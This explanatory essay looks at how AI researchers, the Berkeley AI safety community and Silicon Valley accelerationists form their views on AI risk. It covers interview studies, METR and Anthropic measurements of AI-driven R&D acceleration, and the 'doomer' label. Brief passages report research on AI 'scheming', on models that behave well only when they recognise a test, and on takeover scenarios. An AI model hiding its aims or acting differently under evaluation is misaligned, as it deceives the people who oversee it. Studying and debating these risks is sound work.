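Most of those who saw little danger were academics. Toxicologists showed the opposite pattern, with industry scientists the least worried. The academics seem to have been unconcerned mostly because they doubted the technology would work, and a lab researcher who is sure it will work has more to fear from it.

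### The reasons participants gave

Participants offered several reasons for the gap, and each fits one of the five explanations for a shared view better than the others.

| Reason | Who gave it | Closest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab leaders raise the subject and encourage staff to discuss it | Lab researchers | Social influence on belief |
| Academics who raise it risk ridicule | A doctoral student | Social pressure on speech |
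| Peer review rewards criticism | Academics | Incentives |
| Lab staff have seen progress disprove earlier doubts | A former lab researcher | Different evidence |
| "Deep believers" leave universities for labs | Lab researchers | Selection |
| Investors reward large claims | More sceptical participants | Incentives |

One lab researcher was impressed that the company's leaders brought up their worries unprompted. Another said that even colleagues who did not believe in AGI discussed these questions at work, whereas academics feared losing funding if they discussed them. Regular discussion gives colleagues a chance to persuade one another, but these accounts don't show that anyone changed their mind.

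A doctoral student said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", though the idea circulates freely in Silicon Valley. Academics still saw more obstacles than lab researchers did after the interviewers had promised them anonymity, so at least part of the difference was in what they believed, rather than only in what they were willing to say. Ridicule could have contributed to those beliefs, because people rarely think hard about a subject they can't raise with colleagues.

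A professor described academic scepticism as cultural: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." A reputation for rigour is an incentive, much like a salary. But academics could also point to decades of failed promises about AI, and it is reasonable to treat those as evidence.

The former lab researcher thought that first-hand experience mattered most. People inside the labs remembered what models had been like two and four years earlier, and which objections from that time had since turned out to be false. But outsiders could also follow much of this progress, because the labs released many of their models. Insiders saw it earlier and more closely, but they also had colleagues who remembered the same failed objections, so it is hard to separate the influence of the evidence from that of their peers.

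Some of this testimony deserves more weight because it reflects poorly on the speaker's own side. Academics described the pressure to be sceptical, and people at labs said that believers were more likely to join. By contrast, lab researchers had an obvious reason to see their leaders as open-minded, and sceptics had an obvious reason to see the labs' claims as a sales pitch.

### How much 25 interviews can show

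The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks. Seven participants qualified because they had published on this topic, and 157 of the people invited did not take part. The interviewers also introduced the risk before asking how worried people were. UCL asked an open question about worries without suggesting a particular danger, and received far fewer answers of this kind.

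Recruiting through MATS could also have affected the comparison between labs and universities. People with contacts in an AI safety programme tend to know the lab employees who think about safety, and those employees may be more worried than the engineers they work with. The list of participants gives each person's role but not how the team found them, so readers cannot check whether the lab researchers were recruited mainly through MATS.

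Field alone developed the categories for sorting the answers, and no second person checked them. For the charts that compare employers, the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify each participant's position. The example prompt in the paper included the participant's type of organisation along with the transcript. That label could have affected how Claude classified an ambiguous answer, so that the same sentence counted as confident from a lab researcher and doubtful from a professor. Omitting the label would have been better, although many transcripts probably revealed the employer anyway.

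The small sample is another problem. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If affiliation made no difference, lab researchers would hold at least six of those nine views by chance about once in 18 tries. The counts also depend on how answers are classified. The paper's abstract says that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for internal use, while its results section says that half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected labs to do this.

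Participants also generally reported that their colleagues shared their views. The 2022 survey of language researchers found that people misjudge their own field's opinions, so these reports are weak evidence of what a typical lab employee or professor believes. The interviews are better evidence that certain norms exist, and of how people experience them, than of how common they are.

### The year after the interviews

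Participants named some developments that would change their minds. One lab researcher was waiting for AI to complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. The researcher assumed that the length of tasks AI could complete would double every four months and thought it might take five more doublings, which would put the date in spring 2027.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this on software tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Opus estimate could have been from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest problems. Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites a later METR result of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, at the upper end of what the tests could measure.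 AI may already have passed the 40-hour mark, but those tests were too easy to confirm it.

In September 2026 Anthropic released a more direct estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

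According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, an Italian report on the method, an agent based on Claude classified 15,000 tasks to produce the index, so the model was assessing its own contribution. The 26% is also a share of tasks, not of progress, and could consist largely of routine work. The rise since February is harder to dismiss than the 26% itself, provided the classification stayed consistent.

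METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to internal data, staff and results from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

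Together these findings counter the doubt that AI could contribute much to frontier research. Automated AI research already exists under the broad definition that participants heard. Field and colleagues adapted that definition from a stricter one, which required AI to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Nothing in Anthropic's figures or METR's assessment suggests that AI has met the stricter definition.

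One case gives some evidence against the suspicion that labs exaggerate for investors. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR later judged that the public version of that report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which is when sceptics would most expect inflated claims. Still, this is one report from one company, and companies can also have reasons to play progress down. For example, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which a METR researcher thinks the company has already crossed.

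First-hand impressions proved a poor guide to how much AI raises productivity. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and framing.

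Such doubts have a precedent. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge how AI affects their own work.

Even if a reported 12-fold gain is accurate, research may be going only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff produced per day. Assuming that each line was as useful as before, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

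### Doubts that remain

The doctoral student's objection about rare, valuable ideas remains unresolved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with human researchers' choices at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. This is real progress in the everyday judgement that fills much of a researcher's day, but choosing a good next step within a project is different from thinking of a project that changes the field. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

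Evidence on computing power and data is thinner. METR saw no sign of a significant limit on progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment.

An intelligence explosion requires AI progress to keep accelerating, so a single doubling of the pace is not enough. If one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the series 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24 months, and progress would run into physical limits within two years. If each generation instead takes 90% as long as the one before, the total is ten years. If the pace doubles only once, a new generation arrives every six months and the intervals never shrink further. METR's figure compares one recent period with one earlier period, which cannot show which of these paths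 Anthropic is on. People also still direct the research, so the process has not become self-sustaining.

Academic norms may be loosening. The International Conference on Machine Learning scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026, which is evidence against the idea that only crackpots discuss it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) has co-authors including professors Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. But Hinton and Bengio are too eminent to have much to fear from ridicule, so their participation does not show whether a doctoral student could now raise the subject safely.

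METR's work also comes close to a direct test of the "different evidence" explanation, because it let outsiders examine the insiders' material. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had continued at its old rate apart from one jump. METR changed its view after seeing the internal data. However, two Anthropic researchers met its team frequently and helped with the analysis, so persuasion could account for some of the change.

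Academics cannot repeat the exercise, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative and the models behind the recent acceleration remain unreleased. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. A professor who saw major obstacles in 2025 would therefore have to take METR's word for much of the case against that view.

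## The AI safety community around Berkeley

Outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement on how fast AI research is accelerating, and METR belongs to a small, closely connected field. Much of that field lives and works in and around Berkeley, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it also hired from organisations that fund and recruit for effective altruist causes, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. A professor who distrusts Silicon Valley's views on AGI might therefore hesitate to treat METR as a fully outside check on Anthropic, though these ties don't make its judgement wrong.

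### How two movements became a field

Rationalists try to reason more accurately by studying bias and probability. Their movement grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. He had co-founded an institute in 2000 to build advanced AI, but came to believe that such AI could destroy humanity. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to making advanced AI safe.

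Effective altruists came to AI risk through charity. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority because so many people could live in it. If that is right, a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction could do more good than even a very large number of malaria nets. Yudkowsky described specifically how AI might cause extinction. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed the argument in academic work, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre on the problem at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016.

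Effective altruists also brought money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Another large fund, set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed with his exchange FTX in 2022, but the field kept growing. Applications to MATS, the Berkeley training programme, rose about twentyfold in three years.

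People who join tend to have a lot in common already. According to survey figures in *From Paperclips to Bombs*, 56.5% of LessWrong members work in computing, 67.1% are atheists and 63.9% hold that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. A group like this might find an argument about maximising future welfare persuasive even if its members had never met.

### Four ways the community spreads its ideas

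*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) treats these overlapping circles as one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It examines how forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions hold the community together. Interviewed by Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed said that Bankman-Fried's money had prompted the study, because she wanted to see how a tight-knit group's ideas reached people outside it. Some computer science professors had used his grants to buy time off from teaching, and thought of the money as ordinary research funding.

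**Forums and career advice** take a newcomer from curiosity to a job. A student might join a university reading group, start following LessWrong, get advice from the careers charity 80,000 Hours and then apply to MATS. Along the way, the student learns the field's vocabulary and which problems its members consider important. Existing members control much of this route. LessWrong's moderators review every newcomer's first contribution by hand, and members' votes count for more as they earn approval from others, so a few established members can outvote a larger number of newcomers. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. Its moderators say that applicants need the trust of existing members, and that working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in.

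These rules keep out a lot of bad writing, but they also mean that new ideas have to please people who accepted the old ones. Reading groups have a different weakness, which *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes. Newcomers who are confused by the arguments leave believing the conclusions anyway. Organisers who want the field to grow may not be concerned enough about this. *Now what?* describes the tempting idea that recruiting two people like yourself doubles your impact, and points out that if everybody did this, nobody would be left to do the research.

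**Forecasting** turns a worry into a number that other people can use. A forecaster defines an event, such as the arrival of AGI, and publishes a date or probability for it. Students use the date to decide whether a doctorate is worth the time, and funders use it to choose between projects. As forecasts spread, people also start asking each other for them, which leaves anyone who thinks the number is meaningless with nothing to contribute. Hendrix recalls that the US senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone at a forum on AI for their p(doom).

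Forecasters can earn a reputation by being right on short-range questions, but not on extinction. There they depend on readers finding their reasoning impressive, and most of the most interested readers belong to the same community. Still, a published number gives critics something more definite to dispute than general alarm does.

Research papers can make a community's concept part of ordinary science. One example is "scheming", in which an AI hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate. Researchers first describe the possibility in an essay, then build a test in which a model could behave that way. If it does, later papers can cite an experimental result instead of an essay. A striking example of scheming attracts more attention than a model that behaves normally, so authors who already expect trouble have a reason to look for it and may read too much into what they find. A critique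 quoted in Transformer compares some of this work to ape-language research 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists over-interpreted what the animals did. The critics take the risk itself seriously, but note that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers.

Funding also helps determine which topics flourish. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside neural networks, became so popular that some language technology academics took it up because students were looking for supervisors and funders were looking for researchers to support. Popular topics can also lose support, as when Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of this work.

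Prize competitions let a funder choose the question and the judges. Entrants spend weeks thinking about the problem in the funder's terms, and the winners gain a reputation that may lead to a job. *AI safety prizes* explains that this reputation can draw far more effort than the money alone would. It also warns that prizes suit problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. An argument about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is hard to check, so the outcome depends more on the judges' opinions.

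Some competitions are openly meant to recruit researchers. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, lists competitions on its field-building page as one of the ways it expands the research community. In a recruitment post for the centre, Oliver Z looked forward to a time when most machine-learning researchers would be familiar with the arguments for AI risk.

A prize can go to work that disagrees with the funder. When Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays on AI risk in 2023, one critic complained that it should have used judges with a wider range of opinions. An organiser conceded that most entries would probably come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview, and worried about missing a good point made in an unfamiliar style. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) nevertheless lists an essay arguing that investors did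 not expect AGI for decades. The essay reasoned that people who expected AGI to make them rich or kill them soon would save less, which would raise interest rates, but rates were not high. This conclusion was unwelcome to anyone who expected AGI soon, though the essay reached it through the kind of economic reasoning that effective altruists admire.

Ahmed and colleagues identify plausible channels of influence, but this does not establish how much those channels change anyone's mind. Every science trains students, ranks papers and awards prizes, but here the same small circle unusually often does all of these things and also provides the money. Ahmed also told Hendrix that she had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. If that is common, an outsider could easily mistake several related organisations for independent ones.

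The summary of a later podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, goes further and describes a community that survives by reproducing its own sense of urgency. People who had discovered a real emergency would also keep urging one another to hurry, so the urgency alone does not show whether the danger is real.

The study itself came from a close-knit group. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said they wanted a "supportive" process because reviewers elsewhere had often found such papers too negative or too sweeping. The contributors included prominent members of the AI ethics community, whose objections to AI safety go well beyond its insularity.

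### What people in Berkeley kept to themselves

In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley tried to learn which subjects people there found hard to discuss. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30, most of whom had some involvement in AI alignment. The visitor then wrote 23 short vignettes about roughly ten people, using invented names. Some of the stories seemed typical and others were surprising. The visitor filled a few gaps by interpretation and asked the participants to correct the drafts, which some did thoroughly and others hardly at all. The vignettes are good evidence that these experiences occur, but not of how common they are.

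"Romeo", a graduate who had come for an AI safety programme, felt in his first week that he had come home, after years around people who did not seem to care whether humanity survived. He was worried before he arrived, so his case is an example of selection. But his relief could also make him reluctant to disagree with the group and risk his place in it.

"Hamlet", a young safety researcher, had come to find mentors and feared that they would dismiss him if he asked questions that might sound stupid. He kept quiet instead, apart from an occasional sophisticated remark. If several people do the same, each may take the others' silence for understanding, and a weak step in an argument can go unchallenged.

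Most of "Fang's" friends and colleagues belonged to the effective altruism movement, and he found it hard to think clearly about whether the movement did harm. He feared that his friendships would become superficial if he left, and was trying to make friends elsewhere so that he could consider the question more freely. "Aaron" had organised a local group using discussion templates with the conclusions already filled in. He took this to mean that he should run conversations that seemed open but led to those conclusions, and he later regretted it.

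"Othello" suspected that the effects of a friend's work at an AI lab could range from insignificant to the end of civilisation, but he said nothing because he was unsure and the conversation would have been unbearably awkward. "Taurus" had doubts about a deal in which Google supplied Anthropic with computing power, but hid them from friends at Anthropic, partly because he might apply for a job there himself. Both men hid worries about a lab rather than doubts about the danger of AI, so social pressure in Berkeley can also make people sound less alarmed than they are.

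People in the community get few breaks from these relationships. A visitor who had stayed for up to six weeks at a time estimated that at nearly every social event, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the same office, and at any moment more than a quarter were talking about AI or effective altruism. The visitor had done similar work in Boston, Oxford and Washington and had not found this there.

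Months after the conversations, the visitor asked people whether they still stood by the 23 vignettes before publishing them. They still stood by 11 and felt more strongly about another three, including Othello's. They supported six less strongly, including Hamlet's, and no longer supported three, including Aaron's. Perhaps the people whose support had weakened or gone had grown more confident, or had been describing a bad month. A single visit in early 2023 is also an uncertain guide to a field that has grown so much since.

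### When one argument looks like many

A newcomer who cannot assess every argument about AI has to rely on other people's judgement. This is often sensible, but it can make one person's estimate look like the considered opinion of a whole group.

Suppose Ana studies the question for a year and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40%. On their own, Ben would say 10% and Chloe 20%, but both respect Ana and move halfway towards her estimate, to 25% and 30%. A newcomer who asks all three gets answers that average about 32%, although their separate judgements average 23%. Ana's estimate now has two thirds of the weight in the average instead of one third. The gap between the highest and lowest answers has also halved, so the three seem to agree more than their separate judgements do. If the newcomer adopts 32%, the next person to ask will find four people in rough agreement. Ana may also become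 more confident when she hears how close the others' estimates are to hers.

It was reasonable for Ben and Chloe to adjust their figures, because Ana had studied the subject for longer. The problem was that the adjusted figures were reported as if they were new evidence, so nobody could see how much the opinions overlapped.

Rationalists and effective altruists address this by reporting two figures. An independent impression is what a person would believe without treating other people's beliefs as evidence. An all-things-considered view includes that evidence. Ben would report an independent impression of 10% and an all-things-considered view of 25%, which takes Ana's judgement into account. He can use 25% to make decisions, while anyone collecting opinions uses 10%.

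McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, asking them to answer from their own understanding as far as possible instead of deferring to others. Four thought that people in the field did too little independent thinking. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, complained of "hero worship" towards a few leading thinkers. Another interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it, in which case they cannot correct for it.

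The remedy also doesn't correct mistakes in arguments that people share. If Ben, Chloe and Ana all learned about AI risk from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a mistake in the book could affect all three independent impressions. To catch it, they would need to read the book's critics too, or do research that might prove the book wrong.

It also matters whom people defer to. *Against EA community received wisdom on practical sociological questions* argues that effective altruism's leaders are poor authorities on questions such as how to design an institution, because conventional wisdom on these draws on the trial and error of millions of people. There is no comparable record for the future of AGI, so people are more tempted to copy the opinions of the few who have studied it.

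### Seventeen experts who did not agree

McLean held the interviews between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more disagreement than he had expected. The table shows how many people took each side on some of the main questions. Not every topic came up in every interview, so people not counted on a question may have held either view or none.

| Claim | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first human-level AI will be an adapted version of today's language models | 7 | 4 |
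| AI with the wrong goals could plausibly take over | 7 | 2 |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Mechanistic interpretability is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a mistake | 3 | 1 |

Experts who worried about catastrophe had different kinds in mind. Turner thought the classic takeover story had become less plausible because language models usually understand what people mean, and he expected an AI to seize power only if a person told it to. Nora Belrose, another researcher, put the chance of takeover at about 1%. She was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power, which she put at about 5%. Her total is close to the median for AI researchers overall, so belonging to this community does not require a high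 p(doom). Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and institutions, described a collapse of trust in which people stop using banks and courts because they can't rely on the AI systems those institutions use.

They also criticised their own field. Nine thought it relied too heavily on abstract theory, and eight thought it was too insular. Five said that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, all of which came about partly through worries about AI safety, was probably bad for the world. The people in the Berkeley vignettes had kept similar thoughts to themselves. But McLean had looked for senior people, who can say such things under their own name at much less risk than a graduate who hopes to be hired.

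McLean also chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so the amount of disagreement in his sample doesn't measure disagreement in the field. But nobody was available from MIRI, which is known for its pessimism, so one end of the range was missing. Everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviews therefore count against the idea that the community has a single theory of AI risk, but they don't show whether it is too quick to agree that the risk deserves so much attention.

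Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions a more basic assumption. He thinks AI safety researchers have mistaken possibilities for inevitabilities, and that much of the field assumes any sufficiently capable AI will have an animal-like drive to survive, even though AI systems have not gone through the evolution that gave animals this drive. He made this criticism on the effective altruists' own forum, which shows that fundamental dissent can at least get a hearing there.

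### The price of leaving peer review behind

Early alignment researchers were unlikely to get a fair hearing in universities. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". The researchers built their own forums, training programmes and nonprofits instead, and people in the field now disagree about whether that was a good choice.

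Above all, they gained speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. On LessWrong, an author can get detailed criticism within days. Nonprofits are also free of some constraints that companies impose on research. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching research papers for anything that might look bad, and said people avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish.

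Academic peer review can also be a weak safeguard. Reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some hand the job to ChatGPT. Most machine-learning researchers now post their papers online before anyone has reviewed them, so AI safety researchers are less unusual in doing this than they may seem.

Speed only partly explains the isolation. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, some said they were too busy, but others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, or did not know how to write a machine-learning paper. Researchers in language technology complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. Repeating old work can easily take longer than the three months a researcher might save by skipping a conference. *Disciplined iconoclasm* defends academic publishing mainly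 as a way to get people out of the effective altruist echo chamber and into contact with readers who do not share their assumptions.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers to measure how much outside checking alignment research receives. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. With a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as 28%.

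The result sounds worse than it is, because nobody has had time to do the replications that a new paper might cite. Navaie also coded the papers alone and had no comparison group from mainstream AI, so the pilot cannot show that alignment research is checked less than neighbouring fields. He makes a better argument that it needs more checking. One demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it will never do something dangerous requires ruling out situations that nobody has tested, possibly including some in which the model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

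Navaie proposes a code of practice that journals, funders and labs could use to score safety research, with independent verification as one of its eight principles. Another nonprofit or a university group could provide that verification by repeating the main experiment, so researchers would not have to go back to slow journals. But if the second team had the same funder and friends as the first, it might share the assumption that most needed checking.

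Isolation also hurts the community politically. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community raised the alarm before it built a coalition able to turn public fear into political action. A reader of Transformer added that when researchers address the public, they tend to offer raw technical papers and calculations about billions of future lives, with few stories about people. Such calculations helped bring effective altruists into the field, but they appeal much less to people who don't share the movement's moral assumptions.

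## Founders and investors: how "doomer" became an insult

Many founders and investors in Silicon Valley start from the assumption that technology is the main reason human lives have improved and that slowing it does harm. They often call people who want to slow AI "doomers". Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out their case in two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

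### The case for building fast

Andreessen's argument begins with living standards and the economic growth that raises them. In the manifesto he lists three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He concludes that only technology can keep growth going, because rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of its value, while the rest goes to society. If AI follows that pattern, even enormous profits for the labs would be small compared with everyone else's gains. But the estimate covers only who gets the benefits, so it can't be used to judge how much harm a particular technology might do.

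Andreessen also argues that AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, and he calls the deaths that a slowdown would allow "a form of murder". Whether a delay would save more lives than it lost depends on how much it reduced the risk of extinction. If AI would prevent five million deaths a year, then in a world of eight billion people, a one-year delay would need to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. That is about an eightieth of the 5% risk that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. His argument therefore holds only if the danger is close to zero or a delay would barely reduce it.

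Andreessen mostly argues that the danger is close to zero. He writes that AI is code that people own and control, and that because it never evolved to fight for survival, it has no more wish to kill anyone than a toaster does. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes the opposing view from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that AI companies are deliberately training models to pursue goals because such models are useful. If training can produce goals, the lack of an evolutionary past is not very reassuring. Andreessen also complains that believers in extinction never name a test that would prove them wrong. That is a fair criticism, although nobody has a test that would prove AI will always stay under control either.

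The historical argument is that people have predicted ruin many times and civilisation is still here. Palladium's April 2026 essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming before it reaches AI. Its author traces the first widely popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War and suspects a common social pattern behind them all, but accepts that people should judge the reasoning for each prediction separately.

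A record of false alarms is evidence against a forecaster, but a single false alarm is weak evidence. Suppose two forecasters seem equally credible, and one gives each new technology a 10% chance of ending civilisation while the other gives it 1%. If the first technology proves harmless, the probability that the pessimist had the better estimate falls from 50% to 48%. After ten harmless technologies, it is 28%. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *AI #194*. He thinks people who see a real chance of an AI takeover in 2027 should lose some credibility if nothing happens, about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won.

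More recently, executives and officials have also cited competition with China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until May 2026, told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused. This is a serious objection to America pausing alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that includes China. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Trump that predictions of doom were "inconsistent with ultimately America winning the AI race", according to PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026). Such predictions may well hurt America in the race, but that doesn't affect whether they are true.

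### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a more radical version of the builder position. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, it began as an online movement in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it. Two months later, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) based their case for it on physics. They claim that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and that this is why life and then intelligence appeared. They see capitalism as a further form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whoever uses them best, and they want to speed this process up.

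They also argue against regulation on grounds that don't depend on the physics. An economy is too complicated for any central authority to predict, they say, so a regulator working from a simple model will make mistakes and suppress the variety that markets need to adapt. Many economists would accept much of this. But learning by trial and error requires someone to survive the errors, as competitors do when a bad company goes bankrupt, and nobody would survive human extinction. Much of the dispute between builders and doomers is therefore about whether AI's worst failures would come early enough, and be small enough, to correct.

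Even if physics does favour greater intelligence, it doesn't follow that people should help it along at their own expense. Beff Jezos and bayeslord have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. Andreessen put both pseudonyms at the top of his manifesto's list of "patron saints", but he wants machines to work for people and the human population to grow to 50 billion or more.

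### From an argument to a character flaw

Beff Jezos and bayeslord called their opponents "AGI alarmists". In his June 2023 essay "Why AI will save the world", Andreessen used "doomer" much more broadly, for people who feared extinction, people who worried about hate speech and misinformation, and people who expected AI to destroy jobs. He said on a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The essay answers the doomers' arguments, but it also says that AI safety experts and ethicists "are paid to be doomers" and that concern about AI risk has become a cult.

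Andreessen doesn't use the word "doomer" in his October manifesto, but he makes the same diagnosis. He writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for a campaign against technology. He then says that people who hold these ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, a mixture of bitterness and rage that has given them mistaken values. A critic at 404 Media predicted that objecting to the manifesto would get him called a "decel", a related insult for someone who wants to slow technology down.

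Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies San Francisco's AI culture, explained to 80,000 Hours in 2026 why the insult hurts. Silicon Valley has many factions, but most believe that technological progress is good and has made people richer and freer. To them, anyone who would slow it down over a possible disaster looks like a "pessimistic, low agency, tech-sceptical kind of person". Accelerationists joke that doomers would have stopped the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone on the farm.

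Calling someone a "doomer" shifts the argument from their claims to their temperament. Suppose a founder puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and wants outside testing before each release. A colleague could reply that the figure should be 1%, or that the tests wouldn't catch the problem, and evidence could help settle either point. If the colleague says "doomer" instead, the founder has to defend their temperament, and citing more evidence of danger only makes them sound gloomier. The word also groups this founder, who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, with people who are nearly certain of extinction.

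Sun found that "doomer" carries very low status among founders and venture capitalists but is less damaging inside frontier labs, where many people worry about AGI risk. Technical safety researchers keep their colleagues' respect, partly because scientists as eminent as Hinton have raised the alarm. She worries more about journalists, academics and policy researchers, who have less money and support. Journalists may also face mockery for believing the labs' hype.

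Optimism probably has high status among investors because it makes them money. A fund that puts $1 million into each of ten startups will make five times its money if one returns $50 million, even if the other nine fail completely. Sun gives the example of Luke Nosek, who backed DeepMind when it had no business plan and other investors thought the idea was crazy. People who dwell on failure are unlikely to choose this career, and those who choose it see boldness rewarded, so selection, incentives and experience all encourage optimism. That optimism works when an investor can lose only the stake, but it is a bad way to judge a technology that might kill people who never invested in it.

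### "Doomer" in Washington

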